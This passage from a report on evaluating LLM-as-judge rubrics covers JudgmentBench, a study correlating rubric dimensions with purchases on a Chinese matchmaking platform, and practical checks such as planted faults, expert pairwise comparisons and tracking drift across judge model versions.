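| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent answers ended up with the lowest net score. These rubrics deduct points each time a fault occurs, so a longer answer has more chances to lose points. Without the deductions, the excellent answers scored above the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The deductions made little difference to the lawyers' own rubric scores, so they can't explain the main result. PRBench's negative criteria subtract their points only once, which should reduce this problem.

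JudgmentBench is good evidence that these 30 rubrics missed differences that lawyers noticed, but much weaker evidence that pairwise comparison measures legal quality better than rubrics do in general. It tested only total scores, so it can't show which dimensions work.

Nagl cites JudgmentBench and still recommends rubrics as the default for legal exams because a rubric, unlike a preference for one answer over another, lets a candidate see the standard and challenge how the examiner applied it. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about audits and suggest combining rubrics with preferences. One sensible way to do this is to test a rubric against lawyers' preferences. When most lawyers prefer the answer that the rubric scores lower, the expert can look for the missing criterion.

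### Do the scores predict results?

Experts' preferences are still opinions, so a stricter test is whether higher-scoring answers lead to better results for the people who use them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*. They studied a Chinese matchmaking platform where parents talk to a consultant about finding a partner for their adult child.

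Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations with human consultants on seven dimensions, each from 1 to 5. Company records showed that 25 of the conversations led to a purchase and 35 did not. The correlations with a purchase were:

| Dimension | Correlation with a purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing (when to push forward and when to wait) | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
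| Accuracy about products and prices | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the first two dimensions remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven at once. The total score predicted purchases less well than either of them because it also included dimensions with little connection to a sale. Giving pacing 40% of the weight and memory none raised the total's correlation to 0.35, which is no higher than the correlation for how well the consultant found out what the customer needed.

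Each extra point for pacing was associated with about three times the odds of a purchase, even after the researchers controlled for the number of messages, so longer conversations don't explain the result.

The sample is too small to dismiss the dimensions in the middle of the table. With 60 conversations, the true correlation for empathy could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.08 to 0.41, so empathy might matter as much as pacing. The researchers also didn't test whether the difference between the total and its best dimensions could be due to chance. The judge read whole conversations, so signs that a customer was about to buy may have made the consultant's pacing look better.

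An earlier pilot of 14 conversations gave a misleading result because it pooled human consultants with an AI agent. Conversations that ended without a sale had the higher average score, but ten of those eleven came from the AI agent, which scored well on memory, and all three sales came from human consultants. Among the human consultants alone, higher scores went with more sales.

#### What carries over to law and finance

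The list of useful dimensions doesn't carry over, because a sale is a poor measure of good advice. Suppose a bank tested a rubric on the teacher who wants to borrow $80,000 to invest in a stock fund. An answer that clearly explains the possible loss might make the teacher less likely to take the loan. Risk disclosure would then correlate negatively with sales, and a developer who set the weights by sales would penalise the most useful part of the answer.

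Some dimensions belong in a rubric because the client is entitled to what they measure, whether or not they predict an outcome. On the matchmaking platform, accuracy about products and prices barely predicted purchases, but consultants still must not invent prices. The researchers' redesign treats price accuracy as a pass-or-fail requirement outside the weighted score.

The method of comparing each dimension separately with an independently recorded result does carry over, but a suitable result is hard to find. Yang and colleagues note that a strong legal brief can lose because of bad facts, and a weak one can win because the law is clearly on its side. Win rates would therefore mostly measure the strength of the cases.

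Results closer to the work itself are more promising. A law firm could record how many minutes a supervising lawyer spends correcting each draft, or whether a court rejects a filing for a procedural mistake. An accounting firm could record whether the auditor later adjusts a figure. Each of these results can test particular dimensions. For instance, low scores for Procedural Correctness should predict rejected filings, but there is no reason to expect that of low scores for Supplemental Insight.

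### Checks for a new set of dimensions

Someone who has just written a set of dimensions can run most of these tests on a small scale before publishing any scores.

To check agreement, two experts and the LLM judge mark the same criteria, and the designer calculates kappa and the share of criteria met for each dimension. The sample has to be balanced by dimension, because a random 1,000 of LexRubric's criteria would include only about 40 from Ethics & Safety. With 200 verdicts per dimension and agreement near 80%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The criteria need rewriting if the experts disagree with each other. If only the judge disagrees, the designer needs a better judge or clearer instructions.

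**Plant one fault at a time.** JudgmentBench changed six qualities together, so it couldn't show which criteria responded to which quality. A designer can change one thing in a good answer and see which scores move. For the valuation of Birch Foods, the changes could be:

| Change to a good answer | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Replace $62.5 million with $41.7 million | Financial Accuracy falls |
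| Delete the formula but keep the result | Process Transparency & Auditability falls |
| Delete the statement that 2% growth is an assumption | Handling Uncertainty falls |
| Add two paragraphs on the history of the food industry | No score rises |

If the wrong value also lowers the Handling Uncertainty score, either two criteria overlap or the judge is showing a halo effect. Reading the affected criteria will usually show which. If no score falls, the rubric has a gap. The last row tests for padding.

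**Experts can judge one dimension at a time.** The designer shows experts pairs of answers of similar length and asks which one handles missing facts better. Experts should choose the answer with the higher Handling Uncertainty score clearly more than half the time. With 100 pairs, anything from 40 to 60 such choices could be due to chance. If the Legal Accuracy scores predict the same choices just as well, the two dimensions are probably both measuring general quality.

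Designers can compare the scores with a recorded result, such as the time spent correcting each answer, if one exists. It is best to choose the result and the dimension expected to correlate with it in advance, because with eleven dimensions and several possible results, some will correlate by chance. If the designers change any weights afterwards, they need to test the new weights on different answers.

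**Keeping a fixed set of marked answers helps designers detect changes in the judge.** Companies update their models, and in Sunkavalli's audit all five version changes altered how strictly the judge marked. The largest change, between two versions of Claude Sonnet, lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring the same 20 essays would usually have caught four of the five changes, but catching the smallest, a 19-point shift, would have taken about 100 essays. The same check works for a professional rubric if designers compare each dimension separately, since a new judge could be stricter about citations and more lenient about warnings yet give the same total.
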